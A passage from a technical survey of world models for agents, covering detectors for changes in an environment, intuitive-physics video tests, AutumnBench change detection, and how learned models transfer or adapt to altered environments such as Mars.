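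Suppose a camera above the room produces 64 by 64 colour images with 12,288 values each. Someone repaints the floor, which fills half the image, and all the floor's values rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The average squared error rises by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, although every plan still works. Now suppose the floor keeps its colour but the button breaks. The model predicts an open door, but the door stays closed and appears as a line of eight pixels. Each of their 24 values differs from the prediction by 1, so the error is 24/12,288, or about 0.002. An alarm with a threshold of 0.01 would go off when the floor was repainted but not when the button broke.

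Surprise is the negative log of the probability that the model assigned to what happened, so it takes account of the model's uncertainty. If the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to a move failing on a slippery floor, a failed move has a surprise of 3.3 bits and a successful one 0.15 bits. An agent whose model includes this failure rate should therefore expect an occasional surprise of 3.3 bits.

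An agent can also train several models on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions disagree. The predictions usually agree where the models had plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. The agent can calculate this disagreement before it acts and use it to avoid unfamiliar situations, but it can miss a change in a familiar one. If the button worked in a thousand training runs, all the models will still predict an open door after the button breaks, and their disagreement will be close to zero. To detect the broken button, the agent has to compare the predictions with what happens.

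The last signal comes from latent-space models such as Dreamer, which estimate their internal state z twice at every step. They first predict z from the history and the latest action, then update the estimate with the new image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two estimates measures how much the image changed the estimate. It is small when the door is where the model predicted. It is also small when the representation ignores whatever changed. This prevents false alarms if the model has learned to ignore paint, but the agent can miss a change that matters if the model has learned to ignore keyholes.

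### Setting a threshold

All four signals are numbers, so the agent needs a rule for when a number is high enough to count as a change. In an appendix, Warrier and colleagues describe how an agent with a predictive model could decide. It reports a change at the first step t where

−log p̂(xₜ | history) > κ H[p̂(· | history)]

The left side is the surprise at observation xₜ. H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is the average surprise expected under that prediction. The experimenter tunes the multiplier κ on separate data. The rule sensibly requires a bigger surprise to raise an alarm when the situation is less predictable, but it fails at both extremes.

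Suppose the model predicts four equally likely outcomes. Each has a surprise of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the entropy is also 2 bits. With κ = 2 the threshold is 4 bits, so none of the four can trigger the alarm. If the rules change so that one of them occurs every time, the agent will never report the change.

Now suppose the model is almost certain that the door will open after a press, giving a probability of 0.999 to opening and 0.001 to sticking. The entropy is 0.0114 bits, so the threshold is 0.023 bits. A stuck door has a surprise of about 10 bits and triggers the alarm, even if the door has always stuck once in a thousand presses. A tiny error in the model has the same effect. If the model gives sticking a probability of 0.0001 when the true figure is 0.001, the agent will raise about ten false alarms in 10,000 presses.

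No single value of κ suits both situations. κ would have to be at least 874 to tolerate the sticking door. The threshold would then be about 1,750 bits in the situation with four equally likely outcomes.

Adding up evidence over several steps can help. The *cusum* algorithm, which dates from 1954, keeps a running total

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − Δ)

where eₜ is the anomaly score at step t and Δ is an allowance for normal variation. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold λ. Suppose the score averages 1.0 before a change and 1.5 after it, with Δ = 1.2 and λ = 6. Before the change, the total keeps falling back towards zero. Afterwards it rises by about 0.3 per step and reaches the threshold in about 20 steps, although no single score looks unusual.

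A cusum of surprise cannot detect the change in the case of the four equally likely outcomes, because the surprise is 2 bits both before and after it. The agent would need a second prediction to compare with the first, such as one from a model based on recent frequencies. If that model comes to give the repeated outcome a probability of 0.9, each repeat adds log₂(0.9/0.25) ≈ 1.8 bits of evidence for it over the old model, and ten repeats add about 18 bits.

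### Scores for a detector

Researchers use several measures to compare detectors:

- *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
- *False-positive rate at a fixed detection rate* is the share of normal steps that raise an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch a given share of anomalies, such as 95%.
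- *Detection delay* is the number of steps between the moment a change first becomes observable and the alarm.
- *Time between false alarms* is the average number of steps that the detector runs in an unchanged environment before it raises an alarm.

For example, suppose four normal steps have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two anomalous steps have scores of 3.5 and 6. There are eight ways to pair an anomalous step with a normal one, and the anomalous step has the higher score in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/8. AUROC is convenient for comparing signals because it does not depend on a threshold, but a high AUROC does not guarantee that any threshold will work well in practice.

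A high AUROC can be misleading mainly because changes are rare. Suppose one step in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 99% of anomalies and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal steps. Over 10,000 steps, it will raise on average about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. If the detector outputs only alarm or no alarm, its AUROC is still 0.99. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

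The detector has more than one chance to catch a lasting change. If the agent waits for three alarms in a row, and false alarms are independent, it will average about 0.01 runs of three false alarms per 10,000 steps. A change that shows at every step would still set off three alarms in a row 97% of the time. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, because an agent that wanders into an unfamiliar corner may stay there for a while. Also, a change such as a broken button shows only when the agent uses the button.

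Any report of results has to include both detection delay and false alarms, because a detector can cut its delay to almost nothing by raising an alarm at the slightest deviation.

### Altered games and simulated robots

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) tested three detectors on agents that met an unannounced change. The researchers trained each agent with DreamerV2 in an original environment, then moved it to an altered one and recorded 300 episodes without retraining it. They made 41 alterations across a grid world, four Atari games and four simulated robots or control tasks. They preferred not to wait for reward to fall, since by then it may be too late to recover.

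Their own detector uses DreamerV2's internal state and has no threshold to tune. It compares the model's full estimate of z, based on the history and the new image, with estimates that leave out one or both. No alarm occurs as long as

D(full‖history only) + D(full‖image only) ≤ D(full‖neither)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In words, the detector raises an alarm when the two partial estimates are together further from the full estimate than an estimate based on nothing.

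Suppose z records only whether the door is open. The agent last saw the door closed and has not pressed the button. Without this history or an image, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each state. Given an image of the door, it assigns 0.99 to the state shown, with or without the history.

| What the history predicts | What the agent sees | Left side, bits | Right side, bits | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
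| Closed, with probability 0.99 | Closed | 0 | 0.92 | No |
| Closed, with probability 0.99 | Open | 6.5 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Either, with probability 0.5 | Open | 0.92 | 0.92 | No |

The model in the last row has not learned how the door works. It cannot detect a change in the door because it makes no specific prediction about how the door will behave.

The second detector, PP-Mare, turns the predicted and updated states back into images and measures the average difference between their pixels. The third, RIQN, is an earlier method that compares the predictions of five models with the actual observation and applies CUSUM to the differences. Both need thresholds, which the researchers tuned for each environment.

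The new detector's false-positive rate was at most 1% in every unaltered environment. PP-Mare's was at most 4% in the grid world and the Atari games, while RIQN's averaged 31% in the Atari games and 28% in the control tasks. RIQN was often the fastest to detect changes in a pole-balancing task, but its false-positive rate there reached 68%. If the new detector's 1% limit is a rate per step, it could mean a false alarm every 100 steps or every 100,000.

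The AUROC scores show which changes were easy to detect. For the new detector, they measure the divergence between the predicted and updated states.

| Change | Internal state | Pixels (PP-Mare) | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars have new colours | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 |
| Grid world: a door fails to open with the right key | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.920 |
| Seaquest: gravity | 0.949 | 0.882 | 0.390 |
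| Boxing: only one arm | 0.708 | 0.605 | 0.505 |
| Four-legged robot: lower damping | 0.512 | 0.448 | 0.426 |

In Freeway, all three detectors separated recoloured cars from the originals almost perfectly, although the colour of the cars does not affect how the player should cross the road. Lower damping does change how the robot moves, but all three scored close to chance. Some other changes in dynamics were easy to detect, such as higher friction for a walking robot, where the internal-state detector also scored at least 0.99. These detectors can therefore detect a change in the rules, but a high score does not show that the change mattered. A score below 0.5, such as RIQN's 0.390, means that the detector tended to rate the altered environment as more normal than the original.

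The new detector usually had a higher AUROC than the pixel comparison, but it was not always faster. It took an average of 53 steps to detect the one-armed boxer and 46 to detect the change in gravity, compared with 23 and 24 for PP-Mare.

The result also depends on the world model. When the Freeway cars froze, the divergence had an AUROC of 0.985 with DreamerV2 but only 0.681 with IRIS, a transformer-based world model. Zollicoffer and colleagues had to adapt their formula for IRIS, which may explain part of the difference.

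An anomaly score can be high because the environment has changed or because the agent is seeing an unfamiliar part of the old one, and the score does not distinguish between the two. In one experiment, researchers disabled the goal in a grid world and counted an alarm as correct only if the agent was interacting with the fake goal. The detector was right 49% of the time. It often raised an alarm when the agent saw the back of a door that had always been there, because the agent had learned to walk from left to right during training and had no reason to turn around. When the researchers trained an agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 91%.

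### Videos of impossible events

Psychologists face a similar problem with infants, who cannot say what they expect. In a *violation-of-expectation* test, an infant sees two similar scenes, one of which is physically impossible. In the impossible scene, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen moves away. If infants look longer at this scene, psychologists infer that the infants expected the ball to still be there.

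Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied this test to V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. V-JEPA belongs to the JEPA family, so it predicts a learned representation of the missing part and never its pixels. The test has four steps:

1. The model receives the first frames of a video and predicts the representation of the frames that follow.
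2. It encodes the frames that actually follow.
3. The distance between the two representations is the model's surprise, which here is a prediction error and not a log probability.
4. The experimenter repeats this along both videos of a pair and counts the model as correct if the impossible one has the higher surprise.

Without training on this task, V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, and in 66% and 62% on two other benchmarks, GRASP and InfLevel. Guessing would give 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two multimodal language models that answered in words. All these figures are best cases, because the researchers let each model use the number of past frames that gave it the best score.

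The averages combine very different results for different physical principles. On GRASP, a smaller version of V-JEPA recognised 98% of violations involving support, such as an object that hangs in the air, compared with 58% for untrained networks. But it did not do significantly better than they did on solidity, collisions or constant colour. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may have been rare in the training videos. They also note that V-JEPA cannot take an action as input, so it predicts only as an observer. The test therefore can't show whether a model can predict what will happen when an agent presses a button.

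The comparison with VideoMAEv2 does not by itself establish that pixel prediction is the wrong way to learn physics, because the two models also differ in their training data and objectives. Later results weaken the contrast. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested Cosmos, which they classify as a pixel predictor because its internal representation comes from a network built to reproduce images. Cosmos scored 85% on the original IntPhys scenes, and V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, scored 87%.

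Bordes and colleagues built a harder benchmark of 1,416 realistic videos, in which the key event is out of view part of the time. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a ball rolls along a path that may or may not have a brick on it, and the ball either continues straight or changes course. Going straight is physically possible only without the brick, and changing course only with it. A model that gives one motion a higher surprise score whether or not the brick is there will therefore get half the videos wrong.

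| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

The models fell almost to chance, even though each score is the best of several runs with different settings. The human score is a majority vote of three people, which also raises it somewhat. Bordes and colleagues think memory partly explains the models' low scores, because the models have to keep track of hidden objects for longer. A low score may therefore mean that the model lost track of the ball, not that it predicted the ball would pass through a brick. These results cover models from 2025 and earlier.

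The benchmark also includes a small set of scenes to measure sensitivity to harmless variation. Each scene has three versions that look the same to a person but differ slightly in details such as moving clouds. A language model gets credit only if it is right about all three. Bordes and colleagues found that these differences could change a model's answer, just as new paint can trigger a pixel-based change detector.

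### Change detection in AutumnBench

An AutumnBench agent has to act, and its actions can determine whether the change happens, whereas in the videos the model watches a violation that someone else has arranged. The test begins under the rules that the agent explored. One rule changes when a hidden condition becomes true, for example after a particular action in a particular state. The agent knows that a rule will change, but not which one or when. When it thinks it has seen the change, it reports it, looks back through the frames and chooses the earliest one affected.

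The benchmark defines the *change time* t* as the first step at which the observations so far would have been impossible under the old rules. In the treasure hunt, the old rules allow the bar at the top of the grid to show zero to two blue cells when the probe is on a treasure. If it shows three, t* is that step.

This definition gives a clear answer, but it excludes many changes that a good model should notice. Suppose the sensor's error, which used to be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, is now always 1. The bar then shows two blue cells at every step on a treasure. Ten such readings in a row have a probability of about 1 in 59,000 under the old rules, but they are possible, so t* does not exist. Nor does t* exist if a door that used to open on 70% of presses now opens on 30%. The definition also requires the change to show at the moment it happens. If a button breaks while nobody is using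 it, the first impossible observation comes later, and AutumnBench does not allow that delay.

An answer t scores 1 if it equals t* or t* − 1, and 0 if it is earlier. For later answers, let r = t/t*. The score is then

1.377 / (1 − r e⁻ʳ) − 1.178

| Answer as a multiple of the change time | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.20 |

The penalty depends on the ratio, not the number of steps. An answer that is ten steps late scores 0.71 if the change came at step 10, but nearly 1 if it came at step 100. The score never falls below about 0.2, however late the answer is.

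Warrier and colleagues report these averages over the 43 environments:

| Model | Change-detection score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% |

Opus 4.6 had by far the highest overall score on AutumnBench but had no advantage here. All these scores look even worse given the minimum of 0.2. The benchmark's random agent, which ignores what it sees, triggered the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time on average. If such an agent acted for 1,000 steps and then chose the last frame, it would score at least 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. That is more than three of the six models scored, and not much less than the best. The averages do not show whether a model found a few changes exactly or reported many of them far too late.

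Change detection had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with SWE-bench Verified, which tests real software work, while masked-frame prediction had one of 0.99. Warrier and colleagues attribute the low correlation to a skill that existing benchmarks don't test, reasoning about what would have happened under the old rules. But change-detection scores were also close to those of a blind strategy, so the differences between models may be mostly noise, which would also make the correlation low.

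Every AutumnBench change-detection test contains a change, so the benchmark does not measure how often an agent reports a change when there is none. Although an agent scores 0 if it answers too early, it knows that a change is coming, which makes its task easier than that of a robot that may work for months before anything changes. Researchers could also report a false-alarm rate if they added some tests without a change and did not tell the agent which ones they were.

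### After the alarm

An alarm means only that the agent's observations disagree with its model. Suppose the agent presses the button in A3, walks to B2 and finds the door closed. The button may have broken or moved to another cell, the door may have jammed, or someone else may have pressed the button a second time. The agent can go back, press again and check the door. If the door opens, the button still works; if not, the agent can try pressing in other cells. Finding out which rule changed therefore requires a model of the possible causes and a plan for telling them apart, while noticing the closed door requires only one correct prediction. AutumnBench requires the agent to identify when the rule changed, but not what the new rule is.

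Some systems only need to detect that the environment has changed. One use that Zollicoffer and colleagues propose is for a robot near people to stop and wait for an operator. Novelty detection can also help planners that use world models. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) concludes that the benefits to these planners are significant, but leaves open how they depend on the quality of the model.

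An agent has to revise its model and its plans to keep working in the changed environment. Detecting the change does not guarantee that it will do so, since the language models in AutumnBench often kept using a rule after noticing evidence against it. An agent can also adapt without detecting the change: if it constantly retrains on its latest experience, it will eventually learn that the button has moved without signaling or recording a change.

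## What happens when learned models meet new environments

When the button in the room moves from A3 to A1, an agent can use its old model unchanged, revise it, or learn the room again from scratch. Using the model unchanged (zero-shot transfer) tests whether it is still accurate. Revising it (adaptation) tests whether it helps the agent learn from new evidence. Learning from scratch tests the agent's learning method and may not involve the old model at all.

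The kind of score also matters. Some studies compare a model's predictions with what happened in the new environment, while others record whether an agent completed its task there. Earlier results on objective mismatch showed that better predictions do not always produce better decisions.

Language models make it harder to tell which environments are new, because a model that has never operated an online shop may have been trained on thousands of pages from such shops. In most of the studies below, "new" means only that one stage of training left the environment out.

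### Zero-shot prediction in rearranged rooms

Ghosh trained models on recordings of expert agents in small coordination tasks, such as two agents that meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass. As noted earlier, the models coped better with changed behaviour when a larger share σ of the experts' actions was random. Another experiment changed the place instead. It ran the trained models, without retraining, in seven altered layouts and calculated

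ρ = error in the altered layout / error in the training layout

so that 1 means no loss of accuracy.

In the three layouts that rearranged the space, the median ratio was 1.9 for models trained on almost pure expert behaviour (σ = 0.01) and 5.3 for models trained on almost random behaviour (σ = 0.99). The ratio was worse with more randomness in 93% of 96 paired comparisons. Ghosh's explanation is that random actions take agents to more positions in the training layout but provide no data about positions that exist only in other layouts.

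The rising ratio could mean that exploration ties a model to its training room, or only that the model improved more there than elsewhere. Suppose more exploration reduces a model's error from 0.010 to 0.002 in the training layout and from 0.019 to 0.0106 in a new one. The ratio rises from 1.9 to 5.3 even though predictions improve in both layouts. The ratios therefore show that exploration helps less outside the training layout, but not that it makes predictions there worse.

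One alteration kept the layout and changed only a transition rule, and the ratio stayed close to 1.0 for every value of σ. Ghosh uses this as a control, and the result suggests that unfamiliar positions cause the large ratios. It is weak evidence that the models can cope with a new rule. A model that has not been retrained still predicts by the old rule, so it must be wrong wherever the two rules disagree. Since the ratio stayed near 1, few of the scored transitions probably depended on the change. In another layout, shutting a door made prediction easier because the agents could no longer go far. The best model's error fell to 0.16 times the original.

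Most of the models also received an estimated causal graph, which reduced the influence of variables that did not seem to be causes. A model without the graph usually predicted just as well when trained on the same data. The graph did help in a stretched version of a two-door room where agents saw only part of the state, and Ghosh's own model had 0.53 times the error of the model without a graph. So knowing which variables matter can help a model transfer when information is missing, though using a corrupted graph was worse than using no graph.

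### Better predictions after terminal training

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a more encouraging zero-shot result for language models that simulate software. The researchers started with a 35-billion-parameter model that had no specialised world-model training and used reinforcement learning to improve its predictions of what a terminal would display after each command. They then tested its predictions in the terminal and in three other domains.

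| Domain | Before terminal training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| External tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

All of these scores measure the quality of predictions. Another language model, GPT-5.2, compares each predicted observation with the real one and rates its format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. No agent attempted any tasks in this experiment, so a score of 63.5 in software engineering doesn't mean that an agent solved 63.5% of the programming tasks.

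The researchers conclude that terminal training strengthened general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. That is plausible for web search, which has little in common with a terminal. Software engineering is closer to terminal use because its actions also include shell commands. The gains also appeared within the first ten training steps, as one would expect if the model was partly learning to write like a simulator, for instance by giving the output without commentary. Separate results for factuality and format would help show how much each contributed to the gains.

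### From prediction to action

In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers gave the model multi-step agent tasks after world-model training, with no further training. Its success rate rose from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 42.2% to 47.4% on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. On three benchmarks from domains that the world-model training had left out, scores rose by 9.0 to 11.3 points.

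The predictions the model stated in its reasoning while it worked also improved. It was right about what the terminal would do next 78.3% of the time, compared with 69.9% before this training. But the researchers did not compare the training with the same amount of reinforcement learning on another reasoning exercise, so practice at reasoning could account for part of the improvement.

A learned model can also help an agent improve by simulating the environment during training. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model simulated about 4,000 tasks on OpenClaw, an agent platform that its training had not included. An agent trained on these simulations improved from 47.9 to 55.0 on a real OpenClaw benchmark. When the simulator was Qwen3.6-Plus, which had no specialised world-model training, the agent scored 47.8. This is good evidence that simulator quality mattered, although the two simulators also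 had different base models.

The simulations needed a lot of outside information. In the experiments with external tools, training in a plain simulation lowered the agent's success rate on the Tool Decathlon benchmark from 32.4% to 31.5%. Training raised the rate to 36.1% when the simulator received detailed instructions that described hidden facts, such as the contents of databases, and specified which errors to introduce. The learned model therefore supplied the general behaviour of the tools but relied on the instructions for the details of the particular environment.

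Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, built prediction into the agent's ordinary training. Their method, PaW, adds a second term to the reinforcement-learning loss:

L = L_RL + λ L_WM

L_RL rewards successful actions. L_WM trains the same network to predict the observation that followed each action, using steps the agent has already taken. The weight on L_WM, λ, is 1 minus the ratio of the group's average reward to the maximum possible reward, so prediction counts most when the agent is failing. After training, the agent chooses actions as usual, without simulating anything.

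PaW replaces the usual loss, −log p, with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token, so it does not minimise code length. It also ignores tokens for which p is already above 0.2. The two losses differ most for unpredictable tokens, such as a random product code. At p = 0.001, the gradient on the correct token's score has a magnitude of 0.999 under the usual loss and about 0.001 under PaW's. Training with PaW therefore adjusts the network much less to fit details that nobody could predict.

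Lu and colleagues trained agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household, and separately in WebShop, a simulated online shop. They included two controls with corrupted transitions, one that paired actions with the wrong observations and one that replaced the observations with random tokens. The table gives success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, tested in the environment where it trained.

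| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With PaW | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| With mismatched observations | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| With random observations | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| With PaW, but the usual loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |

Most of the benefit disappeared when the observations were mismatched with the actions, so the agent seems to have gained from learning what its actions do, not just from extra training. The last row, which is also relevant to compression, shows that training on the loss that minimises code length made the agents perform worse than training with no prediction at all.

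In the transfer test, agents trained in ALFWorld worked in WebShop without retraining. PaW raised their average score from 13.2 to 44.8, but their success rate only from 5.7% to 10.8%. WebShop's score gives partial credit for a product that meets some of the customer's requirements, while success requires meeting all of them. If a success counts as 100 points, the unsuccessful attempts earned an average of about 8 points without PaW and 38 with it. About five-sixths of the increase in score therefore came from agents that got closer to the right product but still bought the wrong one.

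Before any training, the same language model scored 23.1 in WebShop and succeeded 5.2% of the time. When prompted to reason before each action, it scored 40.1 and succeeded 11.3% of the time. The agent trained with PaW did about as well as that untrained model. One explanation is that household training damaged skills the model already had, and that learning to predict observations helped preserve them. Lu and colleagues would have to repeat the transfer test with their two corrupted controls to find out whether the agent also carried over knowledge of cause and effect. They ran those controls only within each environment.

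PaW raised agents' success rate on household tasks in unseen ALFWorld environments from 66.7% to 76.3%. The rooms were new, but the commands and the behaviour of objects were familiar.

For comparison, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for agents trained by reinforcement learning without any world-model objective. Each agent trained in one of five environments and was tested in the other four. The average gain in the training environment was about 51 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 41 for one with 7 billion, but only 3.3 and 3.4 points in the other environments.

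In this study, agents trained in ALFWorld improved in WebShop, from 15.3 to 21.9 for the smaller model and from 28.6 to 34.3 for the larger one. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore transfer in the same direction as PaW, although the models and training set-ups differ too much to compare the two results directly.

Some failures had little to do with knowledge of the environment's rules. After the larger model was trained in BabyAI, a grid world that lists the valid actions at every step, its WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this drop to the agent's reliance on the list. ALFWorld causes a different problem. It answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens", so an agent with a good model of kitchens could still fail because it uses the wrong words to open a fridge.

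### Adapting predictions to new data

In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model of websites could quickly learn to simulate other software. They trained WebWorld on about a million sequences of web interactions, then gave it and Qwen3, the model family it was based on, the same small amounts of data from four other domains. They scored the predictions by combining a language model's ratings of factual accuracy with how often that language model mistook a prediction for the real observation.

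| Domain | Qwen3, 1,500 samples | WebWorld, 1,500 samples | Qwen3, 3,000 samples | WebWorld, 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online services (APIs) | 0.088 | 0.299 | 0.258 | 0.292 |
| Code | 0.147 | 0.396 | 0.196 | 0.471 |
| Games | 0.253 | 0.473 | 0.374 | 0.522 |
| Desktop software | 0.322 | 0.705 | 0.511 | 0.719 |

On average, WebWorld scored higher with 1,500 samples than Qwen3 did with 3,000, so its earlier training substantially reduced the data it needed. Its advantage shrank as the data increased, except in code. For online services, WebWorld did not improve between 1,500 and 3,000 samples while Qwen3 nearly caught up, which suggests that the earlier training helped WebWorld learn from fewer samples but did not make the final model better.

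WebWorld learned from its million examples how web pages respond to clicks and how to write predictions in the required format. Xiao and colleagues attribute the low scores of other open models on their main benchmark to mismatched formats. The text format that describes buttons and menus in its web training data can also describe desktop software, where WebWorld scored highest. Training a version on web data in which actions are paired with the wrong observations would show how much of the initial advantage came from familiarity with the format.

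WebWorld's scores in these four domains measure only prediction. The researchers did test agents on websites, where training on 8,000 simulated sequences raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's success rate on the WebArena benchmark from 9.8% to 20.7%. Using WebWorld to look ahead during a task helped much less. Success on simple web tasks rose from 64.3% to 65.9% at best, within the margin of error, when GPT-4o judged the predicted pages. WebWorld also tends to predict that whatever the agent tries will work, a fault that a planner could easily exploit.

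A model can also adapt without any change to its parameters, by using the record of what has happened so far. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Suppose a model has trained in many rooms where the button can be in any of the six cells on the agent's side of the wall. In a new room, it starts by giving each cell a probability of 1/6. If a press in A3 leaves the door closed, the model rules out A3 and gives the other five cells 1/5 each. This counts as adaptation because the model has used data from the new room to revise its predictions.

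Wang and colleagues, in *Context and Diversity Matter* (ICLR 2026), distinguish two ways this can happen. In *environment recognition*, the model identifies which familiar kind of environment it is in. In *environment learning*, it infers dynamics that were not in its training. The search for the button is recognition, because the model had already seen every possible position. If the door opened only after two presses, and no training room had worked that way, the model would have to learn the rule from its observations. They find that environment learning depends on long contexts and diverse training environments. Testing only on rooms like those in training cannot distinguish recognition from learning.

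### Mars and the survival game with altered rules

Mars is one of the few benchmarks that change the rules and score what the agent does. It is based on Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters to earn 22 achievements. Mars has seven variants, which alter the terrain, the conditions for survival, the dependencies between tasks, or several of these at once. For example, cows may attack the player, or stone may yield diamonds. An agent that relies on what the objects' names usually mean will make mistakes.

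In *RoleWorld*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Mars to test a model that separates what an object does from what it is called. In the original game, a teacher language model uses the agent's experience to write rules about roles. One role might be a source that yields some resource when the player uses the right tool. The rule leaves the resource and the tool as parameters to fill in for each object.

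In a new world, the rules stay fixed and RoleWorld revises only the roles and parameters. It keeps several hypotheses H about the objects involved in an interaction and updates their probabilities:

Pₜ(H) ∝ Pₜ₋₁(H) × P(observed outcome | H)

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to "trees yield wood" and 0.2 to "trees yield iron". The player chops a tree and gets iron. The wood hypothesis gave this outcome a probability of 0 and the iron hypothesis gave it 1, so the iron hypothesis now has a probability of 1. If no hypothesis allows the outcome, RoleWorld tries new parameters and then new roles. It accepts only revisions that explain the whole episode better than the old hypothesis did.

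RoleWorld and WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes its world model as a program, each had up to five episodes to learn in the original game and were then tested on the variants without practicing in them first. Three other systems did not learn in the original game but had five episodes of practice in each variant. All the systems except ReAct, which only reasons before acting, kept revising their knowledge during the test. The table shows average reward over the seven variants with two language models choosing the actions.

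| System | Practice before the test | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| IFR | Five episodes in each variant | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| WALL-E | Five episodes in each variant | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| PoE-World | Five episodes in each variant | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| WorldCoder | Up to five episodes in the original game | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| RoleWorld | Up to five episodes in the original game | 6.5 | 8.1 |

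The comparison with WorldCoder is the fairest for RoleWorld, because both had the same kind of experience and the same teacher, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison with systems that practised in the variants is less fair, because those systems had to extract their rules using the same model that chose the actions. In the Qwen3-8B column, their rules therefore came from Qwen3-8B, while RoleWorld's came from a much stronger model. With GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Qwen3-8B, RoleWorld's lead over IFR fell from 4.4 points to 1.3. A version of RoleWorld that learned each variant afresh with the same teacher would show how much the original game contributed.

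Xiao and colleagues also tested RoleWorld with its roles and parameters frozen, which turns adaptation into zero-shot transfer. These results are for Qwen3-8B.

| What changed | Frozen | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| Survival | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Task dependencies | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Terrain and task dependencies | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Survival and task dependencies | 4.8 | 4.3 |
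| All three | 0.2 | 3.0 |

The frozen model was good enough when only the terrain or the survival conditions changed, but useless when only the task dependencies changed. In three of the variants, adaptation changed the results by less than the variation between runs.

Adaptation also depended on good experiments. Without instructions to test uncertain assumptions, RoleWorld's average reward was 3.6, lower than the frozen version's 4.9. Removing the guidance on how to apply the roles reduced the average to 1.2, barely above the 1.0 of a language model acting alone. Replacing the language model with a hand-designed planner, while keeping the roles and the way of revising them the same, raised the average from 6.5 to 12.2. Much of the difference in scores on Mars therefore comes from the agent's decisions rather than its world model.

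RoleWorld can adapt only to changes that its existing roles can describe, which limits what these results can show. It could not represent an entirely new kind of interaction that matched none of those roles.

### World models written as programs

PoE-World's low scores on Mars contrast with its earlier success in Atari games. Its designers, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), describe it in *PoE-World* as a product of experts. A language model writes many short programs, each covering one regularity, such as how a ball bounces. The system combines their predictions by multiplication:

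p(o′ | h, a) ∝ p₁(o′ | h, a)^w₁ × p₂(o′ | h, a)^w₂ × …

where each weight w reflects how much to trust that program. Suppose one program gives "the door opens" a probability of 0.8 and has weight 2, and another gives it 0.3 and has weight 1. The products are 0.8² × 0.3 = 0.192 for opening and 0.2² × 0.7 = 0.028 for staying closed, so the combined probability of opening is about 0.87. When the environment changes, the system can lower the weight of a program that has become wrong without rewriting the others.

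A planner using these programs performed well in Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on altered levels it had not seen. Those levels mostly put familiar kinds of object in new arrangements, so a rule about how a ball bounces still applied. Programs transfer well to such levels because a rule written for one ball applies to any ball in any position, while the neural networks in Ghosh's study had trouble with unfamiliar positions.

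Mars changes what objects do, which makes transfer harder. But PoE-World gained experience in each variant, so its low scores there do not show that old rules caused the failures. That experience may have been too limited, or the agent may have used PoE-World's programs badly. The results also come from a competing system's developers.

### ARC-AGI-3 and learning afresh

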